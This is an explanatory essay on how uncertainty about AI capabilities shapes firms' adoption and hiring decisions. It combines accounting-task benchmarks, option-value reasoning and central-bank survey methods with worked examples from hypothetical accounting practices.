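# How uncertainty about AI capabilities shapes firms' adoption and hiring decisions

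## What are firms uncertain about when they are uncertain about AI?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, firms have had to decide how much AI to buy, how far to rebuild their work around it, and whom to hire in the meantime. These decisions depend on what executives believe AI will be able to do. An executive who thinks AI will soon do a junior employee's work plans differently from one who thinks it will remain a drafting aid, and one who has no idea plans differently from both. Economists have long studied how firms invest when they cannot foresee the return, and central banks in the United States and Britain now survey panels of executives about AI. The survey answers are easy to misread because "uncertainty about AI" covers several kinds of ignorance, and because disagreement among firms is easily mistaken for uncertainty within each firm.

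The partners of a hypothetical 100-person accounting practice are weighing three proposals for next year. They could buy everyone an AI subscription at $300 a head, or $30,000 in total, and cancel at any time. They could redesign the month-end work, in which staff match a client's books against its bank statements and invoices, so that AI does the first pass and people check it. That would cost $250,000, mostly in unrecoverable consultants' fees and staff time. Or they could hire three juniors, who would do the first pass by hand while they learned the trade.

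Firms usually buy AI through subscriptions. *AI, productivity, and work*, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, surveyed 734 senior financial executives at US firms and found that subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending in smaller firms and 54% in large ones. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* reports that the median firm had 118 employees and that the median planned AI investment for 2026 was $35,000.

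The best proposal depends on four things the partners do not know: what AI can do reliably today, what it will be able to do in a year or two, what those abilities are worth to this practice, and what clients, competitors and regulators will do. Uncertainty about the first two is *capability uncertainty*. A firm could resolve it completely and still not know whether to buy, because the other two would remain uncertain.

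### What AI can do, now and soon

The partners may still be unsure about today's AI after trying it, because a single trial teaches them little. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) used the files of six synthetic companies to build audit tasks of the kind that firms give to junior staff. They ran eleven leading models eight times on each of 45 tasks that required completing a workpaper, the spreadsheet where an auditor records checks and conclusions. The best model passed 69% of its attempts, but it passed all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks.

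If the model had the same 69% chance of passing each task, it would have passed all eight attempts on about 5% of them (0.69 to the eighth power). It did so on 20 of the 45 tasks, and on the other 25 it passed about 45% of its attempts. A partner who tries AI on one client's file and likes the result therefore cannot tell whether the model would handle that file reliably. A pass also does not guarantee an error-free workpaper, because the graders checked about ten points in each, and Huang and colleagues warn that errors may lie outside them.

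Models did worse at bookkeeping. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), accounting experts wrote 160 month-end tasks for ten invented companies, and the best of nine models met 56% of the grading criteria. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once in eight tries, or more than 2.6% fully right all eight times. GPT-4 had already averaged 85% across the profession's certification exams in 2023, so exam scores are a poor guide to the daily work. Purpose-built software around the model, based on the set-up used inside the financial software company Ramp, raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average. The partners' redesign would go further, since it would also change what people do, but they should not count on it to make up for the model's lack of reliability.

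The two accounting tests came out two months apart. The best model got all eight attempts right on 44% of tasks in one test and 2.6% in the other. The tests used different tasks, grading and models, and neither used this practice's files, so two well-informed partners could draw opposite conclusions from them. The models' remaining weaknesses have also become harder to identify. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about using AI, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the newest models are often expert, and that where they still fall well short of people, the cause is no longer simple errors or invented facts. A firm can check for arithmetic errors much more easily than for failures it cannot describe.

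It is harder to know what AI will be able to do in a year or two, because the technology keeps changing. Since September 2024, the best scores on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen more than twice as fast as those of models that do not reason step by step. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months of 2026, the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy game to winning over 90% of their runs. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has meanwhile fallen about 13-fold a year.

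A partner who decided in December 2025 that AI could not handle reconciliations was therefore judging a product that its makers have since replaced, at a price that no longer applies. The belief may still be right, but it needs to be tested again. Falling prices do not guarantee a smaller bill. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of running the newest models rises 3- to 18-fold a year even as the price of any fixed level of performance drops. The practice will pay less if last year's quality is good enough, but it may pay more if the partners always want the best model.

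The partners cannot tell from the speed of progress on an index when AI will be able to do a given job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes this problem at Epoch, where researchers tested AI on their own work. In February one of them tried to hand over his tasks, and AI failed all of them. By October, on a new and broader set of tasks, the two leading models met 65% of the standards that the group applies to its own staff, though every output would still have needed revision. Meeting 65% of the standards need not mean being 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easiest standards first. Yet the researchers had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because a model now produced an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch had partly automated that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at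 real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, including the two newest leaders, in which none met the employee standard.

The partners get much of the value of AI on a task once its output no longer needs redoing. They need to know when that will happen for reconciliations, and a rising score is not enough to predict it.

### What it is worth here, and what others will do

A firm that knew exactly what AI could do would still have to work out what AI was worth to its business. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) is a theoretical model of when firms should adopt AI. It defines the yearly surplus from an AI system as $A \times k \times m$, where $m$ is the quality of the AI on the market, $k$ is the firm's own ability to use it (clean data, trained staff, ways of checking the output) and $A$ is the economic importance of the work. Because the terms multiply, an excellent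 model may produce very little surplus in a firm with messy client files. A firm does not improve $k$ by waiting for a better model.

Executives also cannot easily tell from their accounts how much value they have gained after adopting AI. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms report larger productivity gains from AI than their own figures for its effect on revenue and employment imply. They attribute the gap to output that has yet to arrive and quality improvements that revenue does not yet reflect. Executives may also overrate the gains. In the accounting practice, AI might save each bookkeeper five hours a week. Revenue rises if the partners can sell those hours to new clients, but falls if the practice bills by the hour and has no new clients.

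The system's value also depends on who uses it, which matters for the three junior hires. According to Stanford's business school, research on accountants found that senior staff step in when an AI system's confidence drops, while juniors more often accept its output at face value, even when the system has flagged it as uncertain. Juniors gained less as a result. A practice that bought AI and had new recruits check its output would be relying on its least discerning reviewers for the work that most needs judgment.

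Firms may also be uncertain how much of their savings from AI clients will let them keep. In 2025 the accounting firm KPMG told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI or risk losing the work, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). TechSpot's *KPMG asked its own auditor for a discount* reports from UK filings that the fee for auditing KPMG International's accounts then fell from $416,000 to $357,000, about 14%. KPMG also argued that its accounts were simple and that the auditor knew them well, so AI alone may not explain the cut. Still, the episode shows how a client can claim savings that a firm expected to keep. A competitor that cut its prices would have much the same effect, and a regulator that required a qualified accountant to redo every AI check would eliminate part of the savings.

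Reducing one of these uncertainties does not necessarily reduce the others. If AI became clearly reliable at reconciliations, the partners would know more about its capability but perhaps less about their future income, since every rival would have the same tool and every client would know it. By running a trial in their own office, the partners can learn a good deal about what AI does today and what it is worth to them, but very little about the models of 2028 or the next round of fee negotiations.

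### Being unsure, disagreeing and being wrong

Once partners put numbers on their beliefs, four terms keep different things apart. A firm's *expectation* is the average outcome it foresees, for example 2% higher revenue per employee because of AI. Its *subjective uncertainty* is how widely its own probabilities spread around that average, usually given as a standard deviation. If the firm attaches probability $p_i$ to each outcome $x_i$, then

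$$\mu = \sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sum_i p_i (x_i - \mu)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the expectation and $\sigma$ the uncertainty. Some surveys collect the ingredients by asking executives for five possible outcomes and a probability for each.

Two hypothetical practices, Ashby and Birch, each have 100 people and are considering the same $250,000 redesign. Ashby's partners have seen a similar firm do it and expect a modest gain. Birch's partners think it could transform the business or go so badly that clients leave.

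| Change in revenue per employee | Ashby | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance | +1% | −4% |
| 50% chance | +2% | +2% |
| 25% chance | +3% | +8% |
| Expectation | +2% | +2% |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 points | 4.2 points |

Both firms expect 2%, but Birch is six times as uncertain. A researcher who asked each firm only for its average forecast would miss this difference.

*Disagreement* is how far expectations differ between firms. Ashby and Birch have the same expectation, so they do not disagree. Two more firms, Corran and Dale, are certain of 0% and 4% respectively, so they disagree sharply although neither has any doubt. If a researcher pools the probabilities of several firms into one distribution, its variance is the average of the firms' own variances plus the variance of their expectations. The pooled variance for Ashby and Birch (9.25) comes entirely from doubt inside the firms,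 while the variance for Corran and Dale (4) comes entirely from the difference between them. Point forecasts capture only the difference between firms, so a researcher who used them to gauge uncertainty would wrongly conclude that Corran and Dale are the more uncertain pair.

People often treat disagreement about AI as uncertainty about it. Juan Reyes, an economist at King's Business School, does this in *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy*. He treats the lack of consensus about AI's effects as a sign of genuine uncertainty, which he measures by counting newspaper articles that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together. An onlooker who sees experts disagree does have reason to be less sure, but disagreement is weaker evidence that a firm is uncertain. Dale may know that Corran disagrees, think Corran is wrong, and sign the redesign contract tomorrow.

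*Calibration* is the match between stated expectations or probabilities and what later happens. One outcome is rarely enough to judge it. If Birch loses 4%, its partners were not wrong, since they had given that a one-in-four chance. The test is whether, over many forecasts, about a quarter of the outcomes that firms call 25% likely come true. Confidence is separate from calibration. Ashby's narrow range could reflect good information or a failure of imagination, and it's impossible to tell which from the range alone.

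### The same average with a wider spread

For some decisions, only the average should matter to a business that wants to make money. If Ashby and Birch each have revenue of $15 million, one percentage point is worth $150,000 a year to either firm. Counting only one year's gain and assuming no other costs change, both expect $300,000 from the redesign, or $50,000 after paying for it. If they must commit today or never, the redesign is an equally good bet on average for both firms.

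Suppose each firm can first run a $40,000 trial that reveals which outcome it will get, then go ahead only if the redesign is profitable. Ashby would drop the redesign in the 1% case, avoiding a $100,000 loss. Its average gain would be $75,000, but the cost of the trial would reduce that to $35,000, less than it would average by committing at once. Birch would avoid an $850,000 loss in its bad case and keep the $950,000 gain in its good one. Its average gain would be $262,500, or $222,500 after the cost of the trial, more than four times what it would average by committing now. Although the two firms have the same expectation, only Birch does better by running the trial first.

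No real trial reveals that much, and the firm gives up some income while it runs one, but the same reasoning holds. Tewari proves more generally that if the spread of AI's future quality widens while its average stays the same, waiting and piloting become at least as valuable as before, and the value of deploying immediately does not change. A firm that holds back can deploy if AI turns out well and decline if it turns out badly, so a wider spread increases its possible gains without increasing its possible losses. The firm in the model is risk-neutral, so the result does not depend on risk aversion. Partners who could not absorb an $850,000 loss would have a further reason for caution.

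A firm can gain from delaying a decision when it can learn something before it commits and the commitment is hard to undo. Economists call this gain the *option value of waiting*. The spread of possible outcomes hardly affects the decision to buy subscriptions, because the practice can try them and cancel. It is a strong reason to delay the redesign, which is hard to undo. For the three juniors, it gives the practice reasons both to wait and to hire. If AI soon does the first pass well, the practice will have paid to train people for work that no longer exists. If AI does not, a practice that held off hiring will be short of the seniors those juniors would have become, and it cannot make up the missing years of training.

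## How do surveys measure a firm's uncertainty?

Ashby and Birch gave the same forecast, and only their probabilities showed that Birch was much less sure of it. To measure uncertainty in real firms, researchers need executives to put probabilities on their own firms' prospects, in a survey quick enough that they will answer it again the next month. Economists at the Atlanta Fed, the University of Chicago and Stanford spent about a year testing ways to ask for these probabilities before launching the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), a monthly panel of US executives, in 2014. *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, which the Bank of England and the US Census Bureau have since adopted in their own surveys.

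### Five outcomes and five probabilities

An executive on the panel reports how fast the firm's sales grew over the past year. The executive then lists five possible growth rates for the next four quarters, from lowest to highest, and gives each a probability. The five probabilities must add up to 100%. Researchers calculate the firm's expected growth and its subjective uncertainty using the same formulas as for Ashby and Birch.

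Suppose the finance chief of an invented firm thinks sales could shrink by 2%, stay flat, or grow by 2%, 5% or 10%.

| Sales growth | Probability | Adds to the mean | Adds to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | 5% | −0.10 | 0.84 |
| 0% | 35% | 0.00 | 1.54 |
| 2% | 35% | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.50 | 3.12 |
| Total | 100% | 2.1 | 7.2 |

The firm expects growth of 2.1%, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points (the square root of 7.2). More than 40% of the variance comes from the best case, which the finance chief gave only a one-in-twenty chance. If the finance chief had put the best case at 6% instead of 10%, the expectation would have fallen only to 1.9%, but the standard deviation would have fallen to 2.2 points. Measured uncertainty therefore depends a good deal on how extreme people think unlikely outcomes would be, and they have little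 experience to judge this by when a technology is new.

Altig and colleagues also convert each growth rate so that rises and falls of the same proportion count equally, which turns 10% into 9.5%. In the example, this would lower the expectation to about 2.0% and the standard deviation to about 2.6 percentage points.

Executives choose the five outcomes themselves because no set of ready-made brackets suits both a water company and a firm that might double in size. Brackets also hint at which answers are normal. Researchers can offer them to inflation forecasters, who broadly agree on the plausible range. The same researchers found that small changes in wording matter. When they asked for future sales in dollars, some executives added or dropped a digit, or switched between thousands and millions from one survey to the next. Since September 2016 they have asked for growth rates instead.

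In 2019 the median respondent finished the whole survey in 4.4 minutes, and those the researchers interviewed reported little difficulty with the format, even when their own firms forecast in some other way. Most panel members have a background in finance. Altig and colleagues checked three best-selling corporate finance textbooks and found that nearly three-quarters of the examples and exercises about risk used scenarios or discrete probabilities. Many respondents had therefore met the format as students.

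### How the answers behave

Executives on the panel answered questions on each topic every two or three months. In about 95% of cases, they had changed both the sales outcomes and the probabilities since the last time, though most changes were small. This suggests that few were typing in five plausible numbers without thinking, since those who did would probably repeat themselves.

Some of this movement is probably noise. On average, about a third of a change in stated uncertainty had faded by the next survey on the same topic, or more than four-fifths after Altig and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between firms. But the answers also carry information. Firms that stated more uncertainty later revised their forecasts by more and made larger forecast errors, a pattern that careless answers would not produce.

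Uncertainty also rises after a shock in either direction. Among firms that had revised their forecasts equally, those whose sales had risen or fallen by 20% over the past year reported a standard deviation about 2.6 points higher than those whose sales had not changed. A five-point revision to a firm's own forecast was associated with a further 1.2 points. If this pattern holds, a firm whose sales suddenly rose because of AI would become less sure about the following year.

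The standard deviation measures the risk executives perceive, which is less than the risk they face. In an analysis of the SBU data that Altig and colleagues summarise, the economist Jose Maria Barrero found that forecast errors were on average four times as large as the executives' probabilities implied. A firm with a standard deviation of 5 points is very likely less sure than one with 2 points, but the 5 is not a reliable measure of the risk the firm faces.

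The Atlanta Fed averages the firms' standard deviations into a monthly index, giving larger firms more weight up to a ceiling of 500 employees. Researchers compute each firm's standard deviation before averaging, so disagreement between firms does not affect the index. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty*, the index for sales growth was 3.56% in October 2026, somewhat above the roughly 3% that Altig and colleagues reported for 2017 to 2019.

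The difference can't be attributed to AI, because executives give probabilities for their total sales, which also depend on demand, tariffs, interest rates and the loss of a big customer. The index barely moved in 2018 and 2019, while uncertainty about US trade policy soared. When the researchers asked about trade directly, most firms reported little exposure to it, and other worries seem to have eased at the same time. A surge of uncertainty about AI could also fail to show up in the index, so surveys need to ask about AI directly to detect it.

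### Who answers

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked firms in the SBU and three other panels, in Britain, Germany and Australia, the same AI questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The CFO Survey, the source of the previous section's spending figures for small and large firms, included its own AI questions at about the same time.

| Panel | Run by | Firms answering on AI | Who they are |
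|---|---|---|---|
| SBU, US | Atlanta Fed | about 1,100 | 70% chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers |
| Decision Maker Panel (DMP), UK | Bank of England | about 2,000 | over 90% in the same positions |
| Online Panel – Firms, Germany | Bundesbank | about 2,700 | chief executives and finance chiefs |
| Business Outlook Scenarios Survey (BOSS), Australia | Macquarie University | about 600 | 87% in the same senior positions |
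| CFO Survey, US | Duke University, Richmond and Atlanta Feds | 734 | senior financial executives |

The first four counts come from slides that Yotzov and colleagues presented in June 2026. Their paper gives about 2,500 for Germany and nearly 6,000 for the four panels together, so the counts are approximate.

Online surveys of senior people attract impostors. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which as many as 80% of the participants in paid surveys of hard-to-reach groups had lied about who they were. The SBU and the DMP pay nothing, which removes the main reason to lie. Their recruiters telephone a firm to confirm an executive's name and position before admitting that person to the online panel. In Britain, the sales and staff numbers that panel members report also match their companies' filed accounts. The Bundesbank draws its firms from the official business register, and Macquarie's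 researchers check for faked answers.

The CFO Survey relied mainly on its existing panel of about 2,500 executives, of whom 602 answered. That is 24% of the panel, or 45% of those who had taken part at least once in 2024 or 2025. Baslandze and colleagues added 132 executives from two business networks, Financial Executives International and Nasdaq, and from Duke's alumni.

These checks confirm that respondents are real executives at real firms, but not that they know much about AI. In the four-country survey, 28% of respondents did not use AI at all in a typical working week, and the average use was about an hour and a half. Nearly two-thirds of the British respondents are finance directors, who may know more about the budget for AI than about what it can do. All these surveys also record only one person's uncertainty per firm, so they miss any disagreement among a firm's leaders.

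The panels also miss some firms. Between 2014 and 2018, 42% of the US executives whom recruiters reached by telephone agreed to join, and 62% of those who agreed ever answered a survey, so about a quarter of the people reached supplied any data. In 2019 the SBU still had very few firms under five years old, partly because new companies take time to appear on the commercial lists it recruits from. This matters for AI because Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms were somewhat more likely to use it. Surveys also cannot include firms that do not exist yet, including any that AI will make possible.

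### Categories in place of probabilities

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives to choose one of five categories for the effect they expected AI to have on sales per employee over the next three years. The categories were a rise of more than 5%, a rise of less than 5%, no impact, a fall of less than 5% and a fall of more than 5%. The question about employment had the same form. The executives did not give probabilities for these outcomes, although many were used to doing so. Members of the SBU routinely give probabilities for their sales and staff numbers, and the Bank of England modelled its panel on the SBU.

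Ashby and Birch both expected a gain of 2%, so both would have ticked "less than 5%". Their answers would not have recorded the difference between them, and no later analysis could recover it.

The question also doesn't specify whether executives should report the average of the outcomes they expect or the most likely one. An executive might see a 70% chance that AI will do nothing for the firm and a 30% chance that it will raise sales per employee by 10%. The average is a 3% gain, but the most likely outcome is no gain. If the executive reports the most likely outcome, the researchers record a zero. Some of the 60% of firms that answered "no impact" may hold such beliefs, in which case the survey understates what they expect. With a five-point question, the researchers could calculate the average themselves.

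To turn the categories into an average, Yotzov and colleagues gave each a number. They coded small effects as plus or minus 2.5%, large effects as plus or minus 7.5%, and no impact as 0. Across the four countries, 12% of firms expected a large gain in sales per employee, 25% a small one and 60% none. If the remaining 3% all expected small losses, the average is

$$0.12 \times 7.5 + 0.25 \times 2.5 + 0.60 \times 0 - 0.03 \times 2.5 \approx 1.4\%,$$

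which agrees with the published figure of 1.44%.

The weak point is the 7.5 used to code "more than 5%", because that category has no upper limit. "Less than 5%" has two ends and a natural midpoint, but firms expecting gains of 6% and 40% would both choose "more than 5%". The 12% of firms in that category account for 0.9 points of the 1.4-point average, and each extra point in the code adds 0.12 points to the average. The table shows the results for four possible codes, along with the standard deviation of the coded answers across firms, which is a rough measure of disagreement.

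| Code for "more than 5%" | Average expected gain | Spread across firms |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.3% | 2.1 points |
| 7.5% (as published) | 1.4% | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 1.7% | 3.3 points |
| 15% | 2.3% | 4.8 points |

Coding the top group at 15% would raise the average by more than half and almost double the apparent disagreement, even with the same survey answers. The published confidence intervals do not include this effect, because they account for chance differences in which firms replied but treat the codes as fixed.

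The CFO Survey offers a partial check because it uses finer categories for gains (1 to 5%, 5.1 to 10% and more than 10%). At most one in ten of its finance chiefs expected AI to raise output per worker by more than 10% over the next 12 months, so 15% is probably too high as an average for everyone above 5%. But the check covers only one year and one country, and a firm that expects 8% in a year might well expect more in three. Baslandze and colleagues also reran their comparison of productivity measures using the lower and then the upper end of each range, which shows how much the coding matters, though this still requires choosing an upper end for "more than 10%".

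Yotzov and colleagues weight the countries in their headline average by number of responses, so Germany counts for more than twice as much as the United States. Weighting by the size of each economy would have raised the average, because American executives expected the largest gains of the four groups.

Categories are useful because they take seconds to answer and can be used unchanged in surveys in several countries. Yotzov and colleagues want to repeat the questions every six months, and in their June 2026 slides they announced that the wave due between May and July would add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. They did not announce a switch to probabilities, which would make it harder to compare new answers with old ones.

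Surveys could add a probability question and keep the categories. The SBU's monthly special questions have asked for full distributions on other subjects, and other surveys have asked for less detail. In 2017 Japanese researchers gave managers at about 13,600 manufacturing plants a version with three outcomes instead of five. In Germany the ifo institute's business survey collects firms' best and worst cases for sales growth, which gives the range a firm expects but not the probabilities within it. A best and worst case for AI would be enough to distinguish Ashby from Birch.

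### What the substitutes can show

When a survey does not collect probabilities, researchers look for uncertainty in other answers, most obviously "don't know". In the CFO Survey, executives who could not estimate AI's effect on labour productivity could choose "Unsure/Not Applicable". That option combines firms that use AI but cannot tell what it will do with firms that do not use it. Baslandze and colleagues have productivity figures from 699 of their 734 firms for 2025 and from 672 for 2026. The drop could have occurred because more executives were unsure about the future than about the past, or because some got tired and skipped the later question.

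Even a clean "don't know" would count only the firms that would not commit to any answer. Someone from Birch could readily tick "less than 5%" and still think a 4% loss quite possible. A rise in "don't know" answers is decent evidence that more firms feel lost, but it doesn't show how wide a range of outcomes each of the other firms considers possible.

Surveys come closer to measuring capability uncertainty when they ask firms why they haven't invested in AI. The CFO Survey asked firms that had spent nothing on AI in the past year to tick all the reasons that applied, and 33% ticked "Lack of knowledge on the capabilities of AI". Baslandze and colleagues label this answer "Uncertain Capabilities" in their chart, but the two phrases mean different things. A supplier's demonstration might give a firm the knowledge it lacks, but it wouldn't help a firm that has run careful trials and still cannot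 predict what AI will do in 2028. The latter firm is uncertain about capabilities, yet it might not tick the box. The most common answer, at 42%, was that AI is not yet a mature technology, which a firm could tick without being uncertain about what AI can do.

The survey also put this question only to the roughly 300 firms that had not invested. It did not ask firms that had invested whether they too lacked knowledge of what AI could do. If that was just as common among them, it would not explain why the others had not invested. About 100 firms named ignorance of AI's capabilities as one reason for not investing, but their answers do not show how unsure they were or whether they would have invested had they known more.

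The other common substitute is the spread of answers across firms, which is about 2.5 points with the original coding. As with Corran and Dale, a wide spread does not mean that any firm is uncertain. It is also an imperfect measure of disagreement about AI, because each executive answered about their own business. A roofing company that expects 0% and a software company that expects 8% could hold the same view of AI, and both could be right.

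Newspaper counts like the one Reyes uses are further still from the firm, since they record what journalists write about.

A five-point question about AI and sales per employee would fix most of these problems, but it would not isolate uncertainty about AI capabilities. An executive's probabilities would also reflect doubts about the firm's own data, clients and competitors. To separate these, researchers would have to ask every executive for the chance of the same event, for instance that an AI system will reconcile an ordinary client's books with no corrections by the end of 2028. Researchers could then see how sure each executive was and how much executives disagreed, and after 2028 they could check who had been right.

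## What do firms expect AI to do to their productivity?

Executives credit AI with small productivity gains so far and expect larger ones soon. In the summer of 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 9,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia, Canada, Mexico and South Korea. On average, they estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years. They expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three, according to Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter about AI and work that reported both figures.

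The same researchers' winter survey covered nearly 6,000 executives in the first four of these countries. It found a productivity gain of 0.29% over the past three years and an expected gain of 1.44% over the next three. A three-year gain of $G$ is equivalent to a yearly gain of $(1+G)^{1/3}-1$, which makes the two waves comparable.

| | Winter 2025–26, four countries | Summer 2026, seven countries |
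|---|---|---|
| Reported gain, past three years | 0.1% a year | 0.2% a year |
| Expected gain, next three years | 0.5% a year | 0.6% a year |

The change in the mix of countries surveyed could account for much of the rise in expectations. In winter about 40% of the answers came from Germany, where firms expected the smallest gains. If German firms had supplied only 20% of the answers, and the average answer in each country had stayed the same, the winter average would have been 0.54% a year instead of 0.48%. That difference is half of the increase.

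The rise in reported gains is harder to explain this way. Even Australian firms, which reported the largest gains in winter, put them at only about 0.16% a year, so either firms in the three new countries reported much larger gains or firms in the original four reported much more than they had in winter. The two surveys' three-year windows overlap by about two and a half years. If AI contributed almost nothing in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, about half of the total gain reported in summer came in the first half of 2026. Firms would then already be gaining about the 0.6% a year they expect in future. This is a rough inference, because a rounded 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25% and different executives answered the two surveys.

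The comparison is cleaner in Britain, where the Bank of England's panel answered the same questions twice. In early 2025 British executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.5% over three years, and by the winter they expected 1.9%. The share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% over the same months. Part of the increase in expected gains may be due to the second survey's three-year window starting later. Executives who had always expected AI to add 0.2% in the first year, 0.5% in the second and 0.8% in every year after that would have answered 1.5% in the first survey and nearly 2% nine months later.

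American executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years, or about 0.75% a year. US output per hour has grown by something like 1.5% a year since the mid-2000s, so on that measure they expect AI to raise growth by about half. In slides from March 2026, however, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026, *The Impact of AI on Productivity*) summarise the same forecast as roughly a doubling of US productivity growth.

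Economists' estimates differ far more widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who estimates that AI will raise US total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, not only labour) by at most 0.66% over ten years. They also cite Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who estimate that generative AI alone could add 1.5 points a year to labour productivity. The American executives' forecasts fall about halfway between the two.

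### Most firms expect nothing

Few firms expect a gain close to the average. In the winter survey, 60% of firms expected no effect on sales per employee. Executives agreed much more about the effect so far, with 89% reporting none.

Most of the firms that expected no effect still expected to use AI. Three-quarters of all firms expected to use it within three years, so at least 35% of all firms expected both to use it and to see no change in sales per employee. Some may have foreseen a gain too small to mention, and others may use AI too little to notice one. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, concludes that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all.

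Expectations differ more between countries than reported gains do.

| Country | Firms using AI | Reported gain, past three years | Expected gain, next three years | Expected gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 0.24% | 2.25% | 0.74% |
| Britain | 71% | 0.29% | 1.86% | 0.62% |
| Germany | 65% | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.29% |
| Australia | 59% | 0.49% | 0.92% | 0.31% |

Executives do not seem to base their forecasts on the productivity gains their own firms have seen from AI. American and German firms reported the same gain so far, but American firms expected more than two and a half times as much as German firms over the next three years. Australian firms reported twice the American gain so far but expected less than half as much as American firms over the same period.

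Industries show a similar pattern. British firms in information and communications expected the largest productivity gain, 2.8% over three years. Professional and scientific firms, which include accounting practices, expected 2.5%, as did administrative and support firms such as staffing agencies and call centres. Hotels and restaurants expected 1.2% and construction firms 0.7%. Administrative and support firms reported a gain of only 0.2% so far, while wholesalers and retailers reported 0.1% and expected 1.9%.

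Yotzov and colleagues also compared 2,793 British firms, holding industry and other characteristics constant. A firm ten times as large as another expected AI to raise its productivity by about 0.35 percentage points more over three years, and a firm that paid twice as much per employee expected about 0.25 points more. Firms whose directors were on average ten years older expected about 0.2 points less. More productive firms were more likely to use AI but did not expect larger gains from it.

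Country and industry explain little of the disagreement among firms. With the researchers' coding of the answers, firms' expectations in the four countries have a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points, or a variance of about 6.4. The variance between the four national averages is about 0.3, so country accounts for about 5% of the disagreement. The variance between the averages of the British industries, counting each industry equally, is about 0.5. If British firms disagree about as much as the whole sample, industry accounts for 7 or 8%.

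### Faster gains in the CFO Survey

American finance chiefs gave much higher figures in the CFO Survey. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) calculate from these answers that AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025. For 2026 alone, they calculate an expected gain of 1.62% at firms with fewer than 500 employees and 2.41% at larger ones. American firms in the winter survey expected 2.25% over three years. The two forecasts are consistent only if firms expect nearly all of the three-year gain in the first year, which seems unlikely while AI is still improving.

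Differences in the survey questions probably explain part of the gap. Baslandze and colleagues coded the smallest gain that finance chiefs could report as 3% and the largest as 15%, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% in the winter survey. They also calculated the change in productivity from separate answers about revenue and employment, whereas Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee directly. The American forecast therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask for it, and a difference of a few tenths of a point between two surveys is weak evidence of what executives believe.

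The two surveys agree more closely on which industries will gain most. In the CFO Survey, gains exceeded 2% in finance and high-skill services, and were smaller but positive in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

Baslandze and colleagues found that the firms with the largest productivity gains tended to be those that used AI to develop or improve products and to reach or serve customers. Firms that used it to run operations more efficiently or to cut labour costs did not consistently gain more, although cutting labour costs mattered somewhat more at large firms. Extra equipment per worker explained only a small share of the gains, since most firms rent AI through subscriptions.

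If AI helps firms mainly by winning customers from competitors, adding up firms' forecasts could overstate the gain to the economy. An accounting practice that uses AI to answer enquiries faster may take clients from a nearby practice, raising its own revenue per employee and lowering the other's. If both practices expect to gain clients this way, their average forecast will be too high, even if each has a sensible plan. New products carry less of this risk because some of them create sales that no firm would otherwise have made.

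### Why firms disagree

AI may be worth more to some firms than to others. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that American firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee on AI in 2026, while manufacturers expected to spend nearly $900. In the summer survey, just 2% of firms accounted for more than half of all AI spending. Its value may also depend on what firms use it for. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds that AI adoption in Europe is associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly where firms use it for image recognition and for automating processes.

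The differences between firms can be large. Tania Babina and colleagues studied firms from 2018 to 2024, in work summarised by ITIF, a Washington think tank. At firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster, sales per worker grew 6.2 percentage points more over the six years. Most of that period came before generative AI, and firms that were going to grow anyway may have hired more AI staff, so the figure is weak evidence of what an AI subscription will do. It does show that a forecast of more than 5% can be realistic for a firm that invests heavily.

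However, the kind of work a firm does is a poor guide to how much it uses AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a national survey of American workers to show that people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of the workers do. People doing very similar jobs therefore use the same tools quite differently, which could explain why firms in the same industry disagree. One explanation for why similar firms use AI so differently is that their executives expect different things from it. A firm that expects no gains from AI buys little of it, trains nobody to use it and gains nothing, so its forecast partly reflects its own plans.

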